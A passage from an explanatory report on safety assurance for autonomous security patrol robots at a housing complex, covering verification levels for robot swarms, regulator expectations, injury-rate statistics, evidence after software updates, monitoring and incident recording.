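| 7. A person looks at 95 per cent of intrusion alarms within 30 seconds and at all of them within 2 minutes | Drills in the busiest hour, including one in which all six robots call at once |
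| 8. No robot follows a resident or deliberately comes within 2 m of one unless the supervisor orders it | Staged encounters with adult volunteers, including a wheelchair user and a person lying on the ground |
| 9. Every robot runs a software version that the safety case covers | A daily comparison of installed versions with the approved list |

The speeds come from the earlier stopping-distance formula. On wet paving, a robot has to detect a running child from 5.6 metres away at full speed, 3.0 metres away at 0.7 metres per second, and 1.4 metres away at 0.25 metres per second.

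Several requirements conflict. If residents stop to talk in front of a robot, it must slow down to meet requirement 1 and may then fail requirement 4 at the next gate. Testers should therefore measure coverage with people present, because a fleet that passes the two tests separately may fail when it has to meet both requirements at once. A robot that loses contact cannot tell whether the others have too, so requirement 5 has to work whether one robot loses contact or all six do.

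One supervisor cannot meet Requirement 7 when all six robots call at once, so the operator needs more people on call. The drill has to include them.

### One swarm checked at four levels

Requirement 3 resembles a rule that Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues tested on real robots (*Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, 2024). They checked a small version of the cloakroom with a formal model, two levels of simulation and a physical trial. Five robots wandered at random in an arena 3.7 metres square, picked up three carriers and took them to a deposit area. No robot was allowed to enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and only one at a time was allowed in an amber zone around it.

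The levels worked as follows:

1. A simple simulator ran 1,000 trials of 200 seconds each. It assumed that robots always recognised objects correctly, and it removed each carrier once a robot had delivered it.
2. A detailed simulator ran 10 trials with friction, collisions and sensor noise, using the same control software as the real robots.
3. A formal model described the swarm as a set of states, such as searching or avoiding an obstacle, with probabilities of moving between them. A program called PRISM then checked every possible path through the model.
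4. Five real robots ran 5 trials while overhead cameras tracked them.

The swarm broke the fire-exit rule at all four levels, as expected, because the robots' software contained no information about where the exit was. How often it broke the rule varied between levels.

| Average time during a 200-second run | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | About 14 s | 46 s | 73 s |
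| More than one robot in the amber zone | Not reported | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | Not reported | 31 s | 80 s |

If the rule had allowed robots 60 seconds in the red zone, the swarm would have passed in both simulators and failed in the arena. The simulations were least accurate about how long robots gathered, which was four times as long with real robots. This error matters for patrol fleets because many of their hazards, such as a blocked exit, depend on several robots being in the same place.

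The figures from the physical trials are uncertain too. Five trials are few for robots that move at random, and the cameras sometimes lost track of a robot, once for almost 23 seconds. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that running enough physical trials to settle the difference would cost too much.

Formal checking can cover rare sequences that a thousand simulated runs might miss, but it checks only a model of the robots. Here the researchers filled in the model with data from the two simulators, so the simulators' errors carried over into it. The model's agreement with the simulators is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

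The model also leaves out detail to stay small. It counts how many robots are in each state instead of tracking each robot separately. With six states and five robots, this reduces the number of combinations from 6⁵ = 7,776 to 252. With twenty robots, it reduces the number from about 3.7 quadrillion to 53,130. This makes large fleets manageable, but the model cannot follow a particular robot, such as one stuck beside a staircase.

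The formal work also showed that robots in the simple simulator spent more time avoiding obstacles than doing their jobs, so they could stay busy without making progress. The verification engineers noticed that this simulator had no separate state for putting a carrier down, and the designers added one.

For the housing complex, the team could use a formal model to check the stopping rule, the simple simulator to search many thousands of nights for bad cases, and the detailed simulator to rerun the worst of them. Tests on the real robots would then measure how accurate the simulators are. If the robots spend 50% more time near an exit than the detailed simulator predicts, the team should tighten the pass mark for every simulated test that it cannot repeat on site.

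### What regulators asked for

In 2025, Abeywickrama and colleagues reported on a British workshop with six bodies responsible for workplace safety, nuclear sites, railways, shipping, the environment and aviation. Participants discussed robots that inspect railway lines, nuclear facilities and underwater piers, and drones that patrol for fires. The bodies' answers are anonymous and the one-day discussion does not bind them, but it indicates what a regulator might want to see.

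Developers should begin the safety case early in the design, when changing the robot is still cheap. The case should state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and cover fallback modes as well as normal operation. It should also include proof that human operators can intervene when needed, and measures against foreseeable misuse by those operators. The more complex the robot's tasks, the more evidence the case should include.

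The railway group raised the problems most relevant to patrol. Robots beside a track will meet trespassers, whom human staff often handle better, and people may steal the robots. The robots must also stay out of areas where trains run. Participants also warned against giving any robot tasks beyond its original safety limits. A security company takes this risk when it uses a robot dog built for industrial inspection to guard a housing complex.

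The nuclear group advised limiting safety claims to the autonomous parts and relying on proven technology elsewhere. They also wanted hardware that compensates for software errors. In the housing complex, such hardware could be a bumper switch that cuts power to the wheels whatever the software commands.

For underwater robots, participants wanted evidence that performance does not decline over many repetitions of the same task. A patrol robot repeats its rounds thousands of times. At Anniston, the MDARS robot began reporting false intruders only after several months of reliable work, so a two-week trial would have missed the fault.

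### How many injury-free hours are enough

Operators may hope that a long record without injuries can replace much of this work. Suppose injuries happen at a constant rate of λ per robot-hour. The probability of no injury in n hours is then

P = e^(−λn).

The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Setting P = 0.05 gives

λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n.

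To show a rate below one injury per million hours, a fleet therefore needs to run for 3 million hours without an injury. A hundred robots running day and night would take about 3.4 years. The six robots in the housing complex, working eight hours a night, would take 171 years. If one injury occurs, the hundred robots would need about 5.4 years in total.

Kalra and Paddock studied the same problem for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They found that cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries, and concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence before release.

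The formula also assumes that the hours are independent and representative of future use. Identical robots running the same software can fail together, as in the beta-factor model, so their hours aren't fully independent. If a fault appears only on New Year's Eve, when fireworks confuse the cameras, 100 robots working for 3.4 years are exposed to it on only three or four nights, and all of them could fail together each time. Three million hours in quiet corridors are also poor evidence of safety in a courtyard full of teenagers. Knightscope's claimed 4.4 million hours are more than the formula requires, but they don't all come from one robot model in one kind of place.

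### What an update does to the record

Test hours support a reliability claim only for the software version tested, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). If a maker updates 100 robots every month, each version runs for about 73,000 hours across the fleet. Even with no injuries, the upper limit on the injury rate is then 41 per million hours instead of one.

Discarding all earlier evidence after every small change would be excessive, since most updates leave most of the software unchanged. Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for giving that evidence some weight. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to new software versions, new environments and records that include a few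 failures.

As a simplified example, suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that an update keeps the injury rate at one per million hours, and sees a 10 per cent chance that the rate is ten per million. After 73,000 hours without injury, his confidence rises only to about 95 per cent. Most of that confidence comes from what he believed before the robots ran the update, so he needs good evidence for that belief.

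*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers changes in the surroundings rather than the software. Evidence from before a change can count if the assessor has good reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse. A self-driving car tested in autumn and winter might meet this condition in spring, but the housing fleet probably would not. Residents stay out later on warm evenings, so a winter without incidents is weak evidence that the fleet will be safe in July.

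The record also has to contain enough detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether a car should intervene. In an invented log of 50,000 decisions, it intervenes needlessly twice and misses a real danger twice. If the log gives only the total number of errors, four, the assessor cannot tell whether the car braked four times for nothing or failed to brake four times. They found that even cautious use of such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

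One recommendation is to record the software version, sensor data and conditions for each decision where practical. But these records cannot fully settle whether an intervention such as braking was necessary, because the intervention changed what happened next. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without it, and the result depends on how well the simulation predicts people's behavior.

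### Monitoring and retraining

Injuries are too rare to give early warning, so the operator should also monitor events that happen every week, such as near misses, corrections by the safety filter, late visits and losses of contact. If the filter normally intervenes 20 times a week, chance alone would produce a count of 35 or more in fewer than 1 week in 500. After a count that high, the operator should find out what changed, which might be a worn sensor, a new playground or a recent software update.

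AMLAS also requires monitoring of the assumptions behind the safety case. For the housing fleet, these include light levels, the accuracy of the map, the number of people around, and how long messages take to arrive. The safety case should state what happens when an assumption fails. If the lamps go out on one path, for example, the robots could avoid that path while a guard patrols it on foot.

The controller should not learn while on patrol. A robot that changes its own route may stop checking a gate, and nobody would have tested that version of the controller. Developers can instead collect the patrol data, retrain the controller away from the site, and treat the result as a new product. Under AMLAS, developers repeat the deployment stage for every update.

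*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes rules for software agents that would also suit robots:

1. Freeze the new version before the final tests.
2. Test it on data collected after the freeze.
3. Require a worthwhile improvement in at least one goal named in advance.
4. Reject it if any protected ability may have got worse by more than a small, stated margin.
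5. Complete the required approvals, then release it to a small group before everyone else.

The paper tests its statistics only in simulation, so its procedure is reasonable but unproven. Fresh test data matter because developers usually try many versions. If 20 new versions are no better than the old one, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. For a patrol controller, the protected abilities should include stopping for people and keeping watch on the worst-covered gate. A version that cuts average idleness by a tenth but leaves the north gate unwatched for seven minutes would fail.

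Releasing a new controller to a fleet in stages mixes two versions that may never have trained or patrolled together. In a fleet of six, for example, two robots might run the new version for a few days while four run the old one. If the new version relies on teammates passing on the right and the old one does not, the robots may block each other in a passage that six robots running the same version could get through. Testers should therefore run mixed fleets in simulation and on a closed site before the first robot receives the update. They should also test going back to the old version.

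### Poor records of past incidents

A developer who wants to learn from other fleets has little information to use. What is publicly known about patrol robot accidents comes mostly from journalists and the makers' own statements, as with the K5 collision in Palo Alto and the Navy's drone-boat accidents.

Such records are biased in both directions. A robot that falls into a fountain attracts more coverage than one that bruises a cleaner, while an operator bound by a confidentiality clause may report nothing. Legal duties to report cover only some products and some kinds of event. The records also rarely include the hours that robots spent moving, which are needed to calculate an injury rate. Ten injuries would be alarming over a million hours but below the target rate used above over a hundred million.

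For each incident, a useful record would give the type of robot, its software version, its speed at contact, the lighting and weather, what its sensors detected, and what the supervisor saw and did. It would include near misses and failures to detect an intruder as well as injuries. Makers would also report how many hours each model spent moving at each kind of site. An independent body could remove the names of customers and residents before publishing the data.

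Without waiting for a law, an operator such as the owner of the housing complex can use the contract to require the maker to preserve the robot's data after any contact with a person, hand over a full copy within a week, and tell every other customer if the cause could affect their robots.
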